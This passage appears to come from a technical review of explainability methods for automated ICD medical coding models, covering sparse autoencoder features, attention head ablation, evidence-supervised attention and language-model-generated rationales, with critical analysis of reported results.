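The penalty, known as L1, is needed because a long dictionary can build the same vector in many ways. In the example, the three directions add up to zero, so activations of (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 1) and (5, 4, 4) all rebuild the vector (1, 0). Their sums are 1, 4 and 13, so the penalty is smallest for the version with a single active concept. The penalty also makes activations slightly too small. With one active direction of length 1, the loss is $(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = 1 - \lambda/2$ rather than at 1.

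A direction found this way is called a dictionary feature. Ideally it represents one concept, but the loss contains no medical knowledge and doesn't guarantee that.

SPINE, an older method that Wu and colleagues also tested, instead keeps activations sparse by penalising high average activations and pushing individual ones towards 0 or 1. *Glyph* (2026), which applies a sparse autoencoder to embeddings of clinical data, does so by keeping only the $K$ largest of 8,192 activations. It reports that standard sparse autoencoders tend to split concepts into narrow features and neglect the broader ones. That would matter for coding, since a coder needs both "heart failure" and the details that separate its subtypes.

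### From features to codes in AutoCodeDL

Wu and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with 6,144 features on the final-layer token vectors of PLM-ICD, using 38,427 MIMIC-III notes. Replacing the original vectors with the autoencoders' reconstructions lowered PLM-ICD's F1 from 0.262 to 0.258 with the L1 version and 0.260 with SPINE, so the features preserve most of the information the classifier uses.

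The features initially have numbers but no names. To interpret them, the researchers recorded the tokens that activate each feature most strongly. They then linked features to codes by ablation, which means removing a component and measuring what changes. For a token vector with feature $i$ active, they subtracted that feature's part and recalculated the probability of every code:

$$\tilde h = h - f_i d_i , \qquad \delta_{i\ell} = \hat y_\ell(h) - \hat y_\ell(\tilde h) .$$

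The codes with the largest falls $\delta_{i\ell}$ become the feature's entry in the dictionary. The full method, AutoCodeDL, chooses the important tokens for a code with label-wise attention, then looks up the features active in those tokens' vectors. Building the dictionary takes a couple of hours, but decomposing a new note takes about 0.04 seconds.

Some SPINE features are much clearer than others. The strongest tokens for one feature all refer to atrial fibrillation, either written out in full or as "afib". Another feature responds to food, gastric emptying and collapsed lungs, and the researchers could find no theme in a third.

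The wound feature is less specific than the example of "and" suggests. In a dictionary from an earlier autoencoder, the tokens that activate it most strongly include "dehiscence", "wound" and "breakdown", but "first", "sex", "service" and "name" activate it almost equally. Three of the linked codes are for the disruption of a surgical wound (998.3, 998.31 and 998.32), and most of the others concern operations or infections in the chest. The published list does not include 998.59, the code that the feature is supposed to explain. The feature may well represent a surgical wound that reopened, which is medically close to an infected one but has a different code.

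### What the stop-word and steering tests measured

To test the idea on more than one word, Wu and colleagues collected 12,891 stop words (common words such as "and" or "of") that PLM-ICD gave high attention for some code. For each, they found the most active features in its vector and checked whether that code was among the ten codes most strongly linked to those features.

They also tried steering the model. They gave it only padding tokens as input, set one feature at a time to an activation of 50, and counted the codes whose probability rose by at least 0.5. They then built a new dictionary from the codes each feature raised and repeated the stop-word test with it.

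In a third test, medical experts and a language model saw five tokens in context, four that strongly activate a feature and one random token, and had to pick the random one. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The table compares the two sparse autoencoders with three simpler ways of choosing directions: principal components (the directions in which the vectors vary most), the vector's own coordinates, and random directions.

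| Directions | Stop words matched | Codes raised by steering | Stop words matched after steering | Odd one out, experts | Odd one out, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, L1 | 0.91 | 3,449 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Sparse autoencoder, SPINE | 0.89 | 3,681 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Principal components | 0.53 | 511 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Single coordinates | 0.61 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
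| Random | 0.37 | 3,681 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.39 |

The number of codes raised by steering is poor evidence that a feature is meaningful, because random directions raised just as many codes as SPINE features. An activation of 50 is also extreme, since the strongest activations in the published examples from the earlier autoencoder were below 0.5. The match rate after steering is more informative, because SPINE features usually raised the code that had drawn attention to the stop word, while random directions usually did not.

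Steering also showed that only 928 L1 features and 1,353 SPINE features could raise any code by 0.5, although between them they affected well over 3,000 codes. Wu and colleagues conclude that the features probably represent broader concepts than the codes do. Such features could explain why the model predicted a code from a particular family, but often not why it predicted that code rather than another in the same family.

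Experts identified the odd token for 49% of the L1 features and 44% of the random directions. With about 100 features per method, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so this gap could easily be chance. The 12-point gap for SPINE is suggestive but not conclusive. Random directions score far above 20% probably because tokens with similar meanings already have similar vectors, so almost any direction collects some related words. The language model did better, at 58%, when it saw the tokens with the highest attention weights for each code.

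### Whether a matching code reveals the hidden meaning

The test behind the 91% result is easier to pass than it looks, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems that the features uncover the medical meaning behind most odd highlights. The test counts a feature as active if it is above the 96.5th percentile for the token, which allows up to 215 of the 6,144 features. If each feature has ten linked codes and a match with any of them is enough, a single stop word could have as many as 2,150 candidate codes, out of 3,681 in this version of the data. The real number is probably much smaller, because a sparse autoencoder may activate far fewer features on a typical token and the lists of codes overlap.

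The comparison with random directions has a related problem, because the sparse autoencoders may have had more chances to match. The language model's test identified 299 random directions, or 39% of them, which implies a total of about 770. With that total, the same cut-off gives only about 27 active directions per token and 270 candidate codes. Even so, random directions matched 37% of the stop words, well above the 7% expected if those 270 codes were an even sample of the full list. The same common codes probably appear in many directions' lists.

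Even a match on a short list would show only that the feature at "and" usually carries information the model uses for that code, because the links come from measuring which codes' probabilities fall when a feature is removed. It wouldn't show that the feature's tokens would make sense to a medical coder. To test that, someone would have to name each feature from its tokens alone and then judge whether the name supports the code. A stricter test would also edit the note. If text about a healthy scar replaced the text about the wound, the wound feature at "and" should disappear, and the probability of 998.59 should fall by about as much as when the feature is removed directly.

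A feature's name doesn't show which words supplied the information. Attribution could identify them, because an activation $f_i$, like a logit, is a single number computed from the note. For example, the gradient of the wound feature at "and" with respect to the input words could point to "dehiscence" or "wound", which a coder can check.

### A small reduction in spillover

If features separate the meanings in a token's vector, removing the relevant features should affect fewer other codes than deleting the whole vector. Wu and colleagues measured this with the spillover ratio, which divides the fall in the leading code by the total change in all the others.

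| What they removed from the attended tokens | Fall in the leading code | Total change in other codes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary features (L1) | 0.837 | 2.568 | 0.326 |
| Dictionary features (SPINE) | 0.862 | 2.703 | 0.319 |
| The whole token vector | 0.834 | 2.640 | 0.316 |

The ratio improved by only 0.010, and the total change in the other codes fell by less than 3%. With SPINE, that total was higher than for whole tokens, although the ratio was slightly better. This is a weak result for a method meant to isolate the evidence for one code.

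Most of the precision seems to come from label-wise attention. When the researchers ablated L1 features across all tokens instead of only the attended ones, the total change in other codes was 183.5 and the ratio fell to 0.005. The features therefore help interpret the attention map but don't replace it.

In a sufficiency test, keeping only the L1 features of the attended tokens lowered the leading code's probability by 0.143, while substituting vectors from the random encoder raised it by 0.029. By this measure, random vectors would be the better explanation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this raises questions about how the model uses its embedding space.

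### DILA makes the features part of the classifier

AutoCodeDL interprets a model that someone has already trained. Wu, Wu and Sun (2025), in *DILA*, by the same team, instead made the features part of the classifier itself. Each code's attention scores now come directly from the features. If $f_{ni}$ is the activation of feature $i$ at token $n$, the score of that token for code $\ell$ is

$$s_{\ell n} = \sum_i f_{ni}\, M_{i\ell} .$$

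The matrix $M$ has a row for each feature and a column for each code. If the token "and" activates a wound feature at 0.3 and the entry for that feature and code 998.59 is 10, the feature adds 3 to the token's attention score for that code. Because activations are never negative, the sign of an entry shows whether the feature raises or lowers the score. According to the 2024 preprint of *DILA*, the matrix starts from the features active in each code's official description, and the autoencoder and classifier then train together.

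Someone can read a column of $M$ without reading any patient notes. The column for a diabetes code, for example, lists features for low blood sugar, obesity and abnormalities of the pancreas. But the matrix describes only which text a code attends to. DILA still averages the dense vectors $h_n$ and scores the result as PLM-ICD does, so a large entry can increase attention to text that lowers the code's score.

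DILA's loss of accuracy depends on whether it is compared with the published PLM-ICD or a retrained version. The researchers could not use the published model's batch size, so they retrained PLM-ICD under the same conditions as DILA.

| MIMIC-III | DILA | PLM-ICD, retrained | PLM-ICD, published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro-F1 | 54.9 | 54.6 | 59.6 |
| Macro-F1 | 27.2 | 26.5 | 26.6 |
| Macro area under the ROC curve | 91.7 | 92.5 | 95.9 |

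DILA scores only 0.8 points lower than the retrained model on area under the curve and slightly higher on F1. It trails the published model by 4.7 points of micro-F1. A larger batch might close that gap, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

People also found DILA's features easier to recognise than AutoCodeDL's. Two medical experts found the odd one out for 67% and 69% of DILA's features, compared with 43% and 42% for the dense coordinates that PLM-ICD uses to compute attention. When all the examples were random, the experts scored close to the 20% expected from guessing. A language model identified 3,524 of DILA's 6,088 active features, or 58%.

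The experts found it harder to understand how features were linked to codes. They saw a feature and two sets of codes and had to choose the set that the matrix associated with the feature. They were right 73% and 69% of the time, compared with 65% and 60% for the dense model and 50% for guessing. Wu and colleagues found that many of the errors came from the matrix, which had linked recognisable features to unrelated codes. For example, it linked athlete's foot to ovarian cancer.

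Finding such links is useful, but removing them helped little. The code for an injection of platelet inhibitors (99.20) had a feature for chromosome disorders among its strongest entries. After the researchers deleted the wrong entries, the code's false positives fell from 164 to 158, but its false negatives rose from 66 to 68.

They also report that deleting the active entries in a code's column of $M$ lowered that code's probability by 0.954 and left every other code's probability unchanged. The design guarantees the second result, because no other code uses that column. Deleting one code's query in PLM-ICD would also leave the other codes unchanged. The test confirms that the column controls the code's prediction, but it can't show that the features in the column represent separate medical concepts.

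Another option is to choose the concepts in advance. A concept bottleneck scores a list of named concepts and predicts the codes from those scores, so nobody has to guess what a feature means. *ShifaMind* (2026) reports a macro-F1 of 0.164 for a plain concept bottleneck and 0.712 for its own model, which uses the concepts to gate a vector. The gated vector may still carry information that the concept names don't cover.

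### Ablating the encoder's own heads

Features describe the information in the vector at "and", and the encoder's attention heads moved that information there. Switching off a head can show whether it also handles evidence for other diagnoses. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, multiplied each head's output by a mask $\xi_h$, normally 1, and set it to 0 for one head at a time. In a translation model, removing a single head made a statistically significant difference for only 8 of the 96 encoder heads, and for half of those the translations improved. Michel et al. could also remove up to 40% of the heads in BERT together without a noticeable loss in performance.

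A head that matters may still have several jobs. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for these jobs in GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 144 heads. They trained an autoencoder on the joined outputs of all the heads in a layer. Each feature direction then divides into one slice per head, and the length of a slice indicates how much that head contributes:

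$$\text{share}_{ik} = \frac{\| d_{i,k} \|_2}{\sum_j \| d_{i,j} \|_2} ,$$

where $d_{i,k}$ is the slice of feature $i$ that belongs to head $k$. They inspected the ten features with the largest shares for every head and found only 14 heads whose features were all closely related. About 90% of the heads therefore seem to do at least two different things. One head both copied digits from earlier text and helped complete web addresses. Removing it damaged each task more than removing any other head in its layer, which confirms the double role without relying on the autoencoder.

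Ablating attention heads that have two roles can make the wrong role look important. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, studied how language models learn a task from examples in the prompt. Removing the heads that copy repeated patterns reduced accuracy, but some of those heads also encoded the task. When the researchers spared the heads with the strongest task role, removing the copying heads did little more damage than removing random ones in models above a billion parameters. The same confusion could arise with heads that respond to both heart failure and kidney disease, which often occur in the same patients.

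A head's role can also depend on which other heads are active. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) learned a gate between 0 and 1 for every head in several Llama models. They fitted the gates once with a slight pressure to keep heads and once with a slight pressure to remove them, so heads that made no difference were open in one run and closed in the other. Across their tasks, 84% of the heads helped or interfered in at least one of the repeated runs, but very few did so in every run, except in mathematics. The models apparently contain several sets of heads that can do the same job. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* describes a similar problem with backup heads, which become active only after another head is removed.

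### What a table of heads and codes would contain

For a coding model, these methods suggest a table with a row for each encoder head and a column for each code. The entry for head $h$ and code $\ell$ is the average fall in the code's logit when the head is disabled:

$$T_{h\ell} = \frac{1}{|X_\ell|} \sum_{x \in X_\ell} \big[ z_\ell(x) - z_\ell(x \mid h \text{ disabled}) \big] ,$$

where $X_\ell$ is a set of notes for which the code is correct. Replacing the head's output with its average over many notes is safer than replacing it with zero, which can produce vectors unlike any the model has met. An encoder with 144 heads needs 144 extra runs per note, however many codes there are.

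With invented numbers, part of the table might look like this:

| Head | Heart failure | Kidney disease | Wound infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Head A specialises in heart failure. Head C affects all the diagnoses equally, perhaps because it joins the pieces of split words, so its row is of little use for explaining any one of them. Head B appears to serve both heart failure and kidney disease, but its effect on kidney disease might come only from patients who also have heart failure. Repeating the measurement on notes with just one of the two diagnoses would show whether it does. Kissane and colleagues' method could then show whether head B moves one kind of evidence that supports both codes, such as fluid retention, or two unrelated kinds.

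Gradients offer an approximation that takes less computation. Michel and colleagues ranked heads by the average size of $\partial L / \partial \xi_h$, but the loss $L$ combines all the codes. Using $\partial z_\ell / \partial \xi_h$ instead would estimate the effects of all 144 heads on one code in a single backward pass. Contrastive gating, also from Nam and colleagues, could test how much two codes depend on the same heads. It learns gates that preserve one task while disabling another. If no gates could disable the prediction of kidney disease without also damaging the prediction of heart failure, the two codes would be hard to separate at the level of heads.

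No published study appears to contain such a table for PLM-ICD or a similar classifier. *Enhancing Trustworthy Clinical Diagnosis Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2025) ranks a language model's heads by how often their highest attention weight falls on marked diagnostic text, but makes no claim about what those heads cause.

In the closest experiment, *Characterize Then Distill*, Saha Roy (2026) studied Qwen3-14B, a language model with 1,600 attention heads that writes out its codes. The prompt contained a discharge summary and a list of 5,651 diagnosis codes. Because the model writes each code one character at a time, Saha Roy could measure each head's effect on three kinds of choice: the first letter (roughly the ICD chapter), each later character, and the character that distinguishes a code from a similar one mentioned earlier.

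Disabling the eight heads most important for choosing the first letter removed 62% of the model's preference for the letter it had written. Copying their outputs into a run on another patient's note restored 67% of that preference. Random sets of eight heads had almost no effect in either test. One head ranked first for all three kinds of choice, and others were more specialised. One of these attended to earlier mentions of the similar code, and blocking that attention removed the head's effect on the choice between the two codes.

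Two of Saha Roy's checks would also be valuable in a head-by-code table. The first ran the same procedure at positions where the model was not choosing a code. It still flagged 309 heads as helpful and 282 as harmful, so the final ranking subtracts each head's effect at those positions. The second compared the gradient approximation with real ablation. The two agreed only moderately, so the approximation can be used to find candidate heads, but ablation should then check them.

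The experiment shows that a few heads can account for much of a coding decision, and that one head can contribute to several kinds of decision. But it ranks heads separately for each kind of decision and pools the results across all diagnoses. Heart failure and kidney disease could depend on the same eight heads because those heads handle the first letter of any code, even if the medical evidence for each diagnosis reaches them through different parts of the model.

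## Learning explanations from human-marked evidence and from language models

Head ablation and attribution both study a coding model after training. Evidence marked by human coders allows a more direct approach, in which developers train a system to highlight the text that a coder would highlight. What these highlights explain depends on how training changed the model. Training may shift the model's attention without changing which information determines the score, or it may change what the model relies on, for example if developers remove text that the model would otherwise use. Developers can also leave the coding model unchanged and use a separate system to find evidence in the note, but its highlights may be unrelated to the prediction.

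### Training attention on marked evidence

The usual training loss has no term for where in the note the evidence lies. Cheng and colleagues added one. Their model, EffectiveCAN, has a convolutional encoder and separate attention weights for each code. They trained it on the standard MIMIC-III notes plus 181 stays from MDACE with marked evidence, using the loss

$$L = L_{\text{codes}} + \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_n p_{\ell n} \log \frac{p_{\ell n}}{\alpha_{\ell n}} .$$

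The added term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written here in its usual form. It measures how far the attention weights $\alpha_{\ell n}$ are from target weights $p_{\ell n}$ based on the coder's marks. If a coder marked two tokens for a code, each could have a target of 0.5 and every other token a target of 0. The gradient of this term on a token's attention score is simple:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{KL}_\ell}{\partial s_{\ell n}} = \alpha_{\ell n} - p_{\ell n} .$$

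A marked token with an attention weight of 0.001 and a target of 0.5 therefore gets a strong push, 0.499 before scaling by $\lambda$, where the coding loss alone would give it almost none. But the new gradient doesn't contain the output weights $\beta_\ell$, so it pushes attention toward the marked words whether or not their vectors raise the code's score. Those vectors can also still carry information from elsewhere in the note.

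The formula also shows why this training would not make a single shared head explain one diagnosis at a time. The gradient, summed over the codes with marked evidence, is zero when the head's attention equals the average of those codes' targets. In a patient with diabetes and heart failure, the head would learn to highlight the evidence for both, whichever diagnosis the user asked about.

Cheng and colleagues also tried two tagging layers, which use the encoder's output and the attention weights to label each token as evidence or not. All the methods used a cut-off tuned on separate notes.

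| Method | Token precision | Token recall | Token F1 | Exact span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, no evidence in training | 40.1 | 33.2 | 36.2 | 25.3 |
| Attention trained on evidence | 40.5 | 46.3 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| Linear tagging layer | 45.6 | 36.3 | 40.4 | 27.3 |
| Convolutional tagging layer | 35.5 | 51.1 | 41.9 | 26.2 |

Training attention on marked evidence raised recall by 13 points and left precision almost unchanged. Coding accuracy also barely changed, with an F1 on the development notes of 58.3 without this training and 58.1 with it. Token F1 on the same notes rose only from 32.0 to 33.2 with 121 marked stays, then to 36.2 with 181 and 36.8 with 242.

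The trained model still had difficulty with longer evidence. In a sample of 50 outputs, it got 30 of 33 single-token spans exactly right but only 3 of 17 longer ones. It highlighted "compartment" where the coder had marked "compartment syndrome of left lower extremity". That highlight could lead a reviewer to the passage, but it leaves out the body site.

Edin and colleagues applied the same kind of supervision to their version of PLM-ICD. It improved the attention-based highlights, but with gradient-based methods the supervised model's highlights were less plausible than those of models trained with input gradient regularization or token masking. This would be expected if supervision mainly changes attention and has less effect on which input words the score depends on. Sufficiency, where lower is better, was twice as high for the supervised model's attention as for AttInGrad on a model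 trained with token masking. Both the model and the explanation method differ in that comparison, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the supervision.

### What the marked evidence buys

Beckh and colleagues compared a supervised and an unsupervised model from Edin and colleagues' collection more directly, explaining both with AttInGrad. The unsupervised model had input gradient regularization instead of evidence training. For each type, they used whichever of ten seeds gave the best explanations, so the results don't describe typical models.

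The supervised model highlighted at least one correct token in roughly 80% of the 586 test cases. It had more exact matches than the unsupervised model and fewer cases with no match or no highlight, but the two models fell into the same match category in 74% of cases. Where only the supervised model matched the coder exactly, the unsupervised model nearly always had a proximate or partial match, and it missed the evidence completely in only two cases. Supervision therefore mostly made highlights more exact where the unsupervised model had already found the right passage. It didn't improve code prediction, since the supervised model predicted 374 codes correctly and the unsupervised model predicted 379.

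Beckh and colleagues recommend paying for annotation if a tool needs exact matches, and suggest it may be unnecessary otherwise. The cost recurs because each coding system and each new version needs its own marked evidence. Edin and colleagues had also shown that AttInGrad on an ordinary model comes close to supervised attention.

The model's confidence in a code was a poor indicator of the highlight's quality. For the supervised model, the average probability was 0.61 for exact matches and 0.69 for partial ones. Highlight length was more informative, since across all 50 trained models, the models were more likely to have missed codes with very short highlights.

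### Steering attention towards keywords

A list of diagnostic keywords takes much less work to produce than marked evidence. Paul and Ogbuokiri (2026), in *Interpretable Dynamic Rule Attention for Medical Coding*, use keyword matching to bias the attention of BioClinicalBERT, a transformer pretrained on clinical text. On the full set of ICD-9 codes in MIMIC-III, micro-F1 rose from 0.330 to 0.384, with a larger gain in recall (0.285 to 0.353) than in precision (0.391 to 0.420). Both F1 scores are far below the 0.539 that CAML reached on its version of the task, so the rules may help mainly because the starting model is weak.

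The share of attention on keywords also increased ($p < 10^{-15}$). The bias is meant to raise that share, so the test confirms that it works but provides little evidence about whether the explanations are better.

All the codes share BioClinicalBERT's own attention heads, and Paul and Ogbuokiri left the core transformer unchanged. If the bias acts on those heads, it gives the same words the same extra attention for every code. Suppose "insulin" and "furosemide" are keywords in the three-word note from the earlier examples, and the bias adds 1 to the attention score of each. Their combined weight rises from 0.75 to 0.89, and the map looks more medical. But the weight of "insulin" also rises from 0.40 to 0.47 in the heart failure prediction, where its contribution goes from −0.20 to −0.24. More attention to a diagnostic keyword doesn't show which diagnosis the keyword supports, or even whether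 it raised the score.

### Removing text before the model reads it

Robustness training, which discourages reliance on irrelevant words, barely changed AttInGrad's highlights. Deleting irrelevant text beforehand is a more certain way to prevent that reliance. In *Less is More*, Douglas, Gan and colleagues (2025) reduce each MIMIC-IV discharge summary to a list of clinical entities before passing it to a version of PLM-ICD.

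The pipeline's first model finds disorders, findings, procedures, medications and background circumstances, including modifiers such as "acute" or "left". Another model classifies each entity as present, absent, possible, hypothetical or about someone other than the patient. The pipeline drops normal findings and absent or hypothetical conditions. It keeps and labels possible diagnoses, and leaves the remaining entities in their original order under the section headings. Douglas and colleagues trained the entity finder on 400 summaries in which they had marked 85,328 entities.

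| | Full text | Entities only |
|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 1,627 | 353 |
| Micro-F1 | 59.6 | 58.8 |
| Macro-F1 | 26.1 | 24.8 |
| Training time in hours | 28.8 | 10.9 |

Cutting 78% of the words lowered micro-F1 by less than one point, though the drop was somewhat larger for rarer codes. Cutting also guarantees, as no attention map can, that the coding model doesn't use the removed text. If the pipeline removes "lungs clear", the model can't use that phrase for or against pneumonia, and no explanation can wrongly present it as evidence.

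The filter is the same for every code, so it doesn't separate evidence for one diagnosis from evidence for another. "Furosemide" stays in the text and could still appear in an explanation of diabetes. Douglas and colleagues therefore run AttInGrad for each code, then extend each highlight to the whole entity. If "Heart" has a high score, the tool shows "Heart failure with preserved ejection fraction". This is much easier to read than a fragment, but the model may not have used the added words, so a coder can't tell from the highlight whether "preserved" affected the prediction.

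### Evidence from a language model

A separate system can find evidence without changing the coding model. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* compares the attention highlights of CAML, LAAT and PLM-ICD with passages selected by language models. The researchers gave each language model a note, one assigned code and the code's description, and asked it to copy out the related text. They also tried a simple baseline that highlights medical terms linked to the code in an existing dataset. The results are for 64 summaries from RD-IV-10.

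| Source of highlights | Tokens highlighted per marked token | Precision | Recall | Exact token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAML attention | 13.2 | 1.7 | 21.8 | 3.1 |
| LAAT attention | 14.1 | 2.7 | 37.3 | 5.0 |
| PLM-ICD attention | 13.9 | 2.3 | 31.8 | 4.3 |
| Linked medical terms | 0.5 | 9.6 | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 2.5 | 19.4 | 48.9 | 27.8 |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 2.4 | 21.3 | 51.5 | 30.1 |

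The gap between attention and Gemini is partly due to highlight length. The paper labels the attention scores as results for the top 200 tokens, but its appendix shows that they come from the top 10% of each note. With 200 tokens, the scores are 2.7 for CAML and 4.1 for the other two. Both settings highlight far more text than the marked evidence, so even if the highlights contained every marked token, their F1 would be only 13 to 14% with the top 10% and 10 to 13% with 200 tokens.

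Shorter highlights raise the scores, though not to Gemini's level. In another test on summaries with at least one of the 50 most common codes, PLM-ICD scored 8.1% or 9.5% with 50 tokens, depending on its training data. Judging by its precision and recall, perfect highlights of that length would score only about 27 to 29%. Cheng and colleagues and Edin and colleagues tuned a cut-off instead of fixing the length, and in both studies attention without evidence training scored about 36 to 37%. They used MDACE's shorter marks, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a score of 3 to 5% clearly understates what attention can do.

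Gemini's advantage is still real, because it highlighted about a sixth as much text as LAAT but found more of the marked tokens (51.5% recall, compared with 37.3%). Its F1 of 30 is also better than it looks, since the dataset's two annotators agreed with an F1 of only 53.

Adding marked examples from five notes to the prompt improved the results for all five codes tested. Token F1 rose from 27.0 to 53.8 for hypertension and from 35.8 to 45.8 for long-term use of anticoagulants (Z79.01). The examples for Z79.01 included the antiplatelet drugs "Plavix" and "aspirin", so part of that gain may come from the model copying the annotator's errors.

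Gemini received one code at a time because it returned incomplete evidence when the prompt listed all of a note's codes. An average MIMIC-IV note therefore needs about 16 prompts. Even when given a single code, Gemini can return evidence for a different condition. For inflammatory disorders of the scrotum (N49.2), it found "right scrotal fluctuance", which the annotator had missed, but also returned "Perineal abscess", a neighbouring condition.

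### Teaching a smaller model to tag evidence

The researchers then added Gemini's highlights to PLM-ICD's training loss, as Cheng and colleagues had done with human marks. This raised exact token F1 only from 9.5 to 10.6 and left coding accuracy almost unchanged.

A different design had a much larger effect. The researchers trained an entity-recognition model to tag each token with the code it supports, or with no code. In "type 2 diabetes", for example, the model tags all three words with E11.9, so it finds the evidence and assigns the code in the same step. The researchers trained the model on 5,000 notes with the 50 most common codes and compared it with PLM-ICD.

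| | Exact token F1 | Exact span F1 | Coding micro-F1 | Coding macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD, top 50 tokens | 8.1 | 4.1 | 68.2 | 61.1 |
| Tagger | 21.8 | 26.5 | 67.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 29.4 | 18.2 | – | – |

The tagger matched whole spans better than Gemini, its teacher, probably because it learned consistent patterns from thousands of imperfect examples. Its macro-F1 for coding was 7.6 points below PLM-ICD's. Its micro-F1 was only 0.4 points lower, but it had higher recall (76.3 versus 68.8) and lower precision (60.9 versus 67.6), so a reviewer would have fewer missing codes to add but more wrong ones to reject. More data may not close the gap, since the tagger did no better with 5,000 notes than with 3,000.

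The tagger's highlights are more closely linked to its predictions than an attention map is, because the tags themselves assign the codes. But ordinary entity tagging gives each token a single label. If "metastatic" supports both cancer in the brain and cancer in the bones, the tagger can assign it to only one. It therefore avoids mixing evidence for different diagnoses partly by excluding evidence that two diagnoses properly share.

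### Support for the code or the model's reasons

The main objection to Gemini's highlights is that they may be convincing without showing why PLM-ICD predicted the code, because Gemini has no access to PLM-ICD's calculations. If PLM-ICD predicts kidney disease because the note mentions cardiomyopathy, Gemini may highlight a creatinine value that supports the code, and the reviewer will not learn that the prediction rested on an association between the two conditions.

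PLM-ICD's own highlights contain much of the text it uses, even though they look implausible. When the researchers removed the 200 tokens it attended to most from MIMIC-IV notes, precision at 8 on the full code set fell from 69.8% to 36.3%. They didn't repeat the test with Gemini's passages. Doing so for each code would show how often the classifier relied on the text that supports a diagnosis.

One can reply that a reviewer often doesn't need the model's reasons. A coder has to decide whether the note justifies the code, and Edin and colleagues describe finding the evidence as the slow part of checking a suggestion. If a passage clearly documents kidney disease, the code is justified even if the classifier suggested it for a bad reason.

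I find no conflict between these positions once the use is clear.

A coder approving one bill needs evidence that supports the code, but a hospital deciding whether to trust the classifier on future notes needs to know what the classifier relies on.

The reply is weakest when the predicted code is wrong. RD-IV-10 covers only codes that the hospital had assigned, so the scores don't show what Gemini returns for a code that doesn't apply. Its prompt was to find related text, with no instruction for cases where there was none. A system that always returns something could make a false prediction look documented. Zhang and colleagues avoided this when they used Llama 3.3 to extract evidence for training, because their prompt included the option of reporting no evidence.

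### Coders that write the evidence first

Some systems try to answer the objection by finding the evidence before they choose a code. An early example is *Entity Anchored ICD Coding* (DeYoung, Shing and colleagues, 2022), which addresses the problem that most models don't report a medical entity as the cause of a prediction. According to Douglas and colleagues, it extracts disease names with the words around them, links them to candidate codes and then ranks the candidates. It outperformed CAML.

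Zhang and colleagues' 2026 language model outputs a passage from the note, then the code or codes that the passage supports, then the official descriptions of those codes. It can therefore show explicitly that one passage supports two diagnoses.

Its training separates learning the codes from learning to read long notes. The model first learns to assign codes to about 200,000 short passages. Many come from MIMIC-IV notes, and Llama 3.3 wrote others for codes with few or no examples. Each synthetic passage had to include the details that distinguish its code from adjacent ones, such as the side of the body. The model then learns to process whole documents from just 248 notes with evidence, while still training on the short passages. Zhang and colleagues compared this with training the same base model on about 120,000 full notes.

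| Training | Micro-F1, hospital records | Micro-F1, outpatient notes | Training time in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000 notes, codes only | 47.0 | 47.9 | 252 |
| 120,000 notes, evidence before codes | 55.7 | 53.6 | 264 |
| 200,000 passages and 248 notes, evidence before codes | 57.2 | 67.3 | 22 |

On the hospital records, most of the improvement came with the switch to writing evidence first. Part of that improvement may come from knowledge passed on by the much larger Llama model that supplied the evidence. On outpatient notes, the short passages made the bigger difference.

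Writing the evidence first doesn't guarantee that the code depends on it. The model still has access to the entire note when it generates a code, so it could quote "acute systolic heart failure" and base the code on something else. This is easier to test than in a classifier, because one can change the quotation to "chronic systolic heart failure" without changing the note, then let the model continue. If the code changes from I50.21 (acute) to I50.22 (chronic), the model used the quotation. If it stays at I50.21, the model probably took the code from elsewhere in the note.
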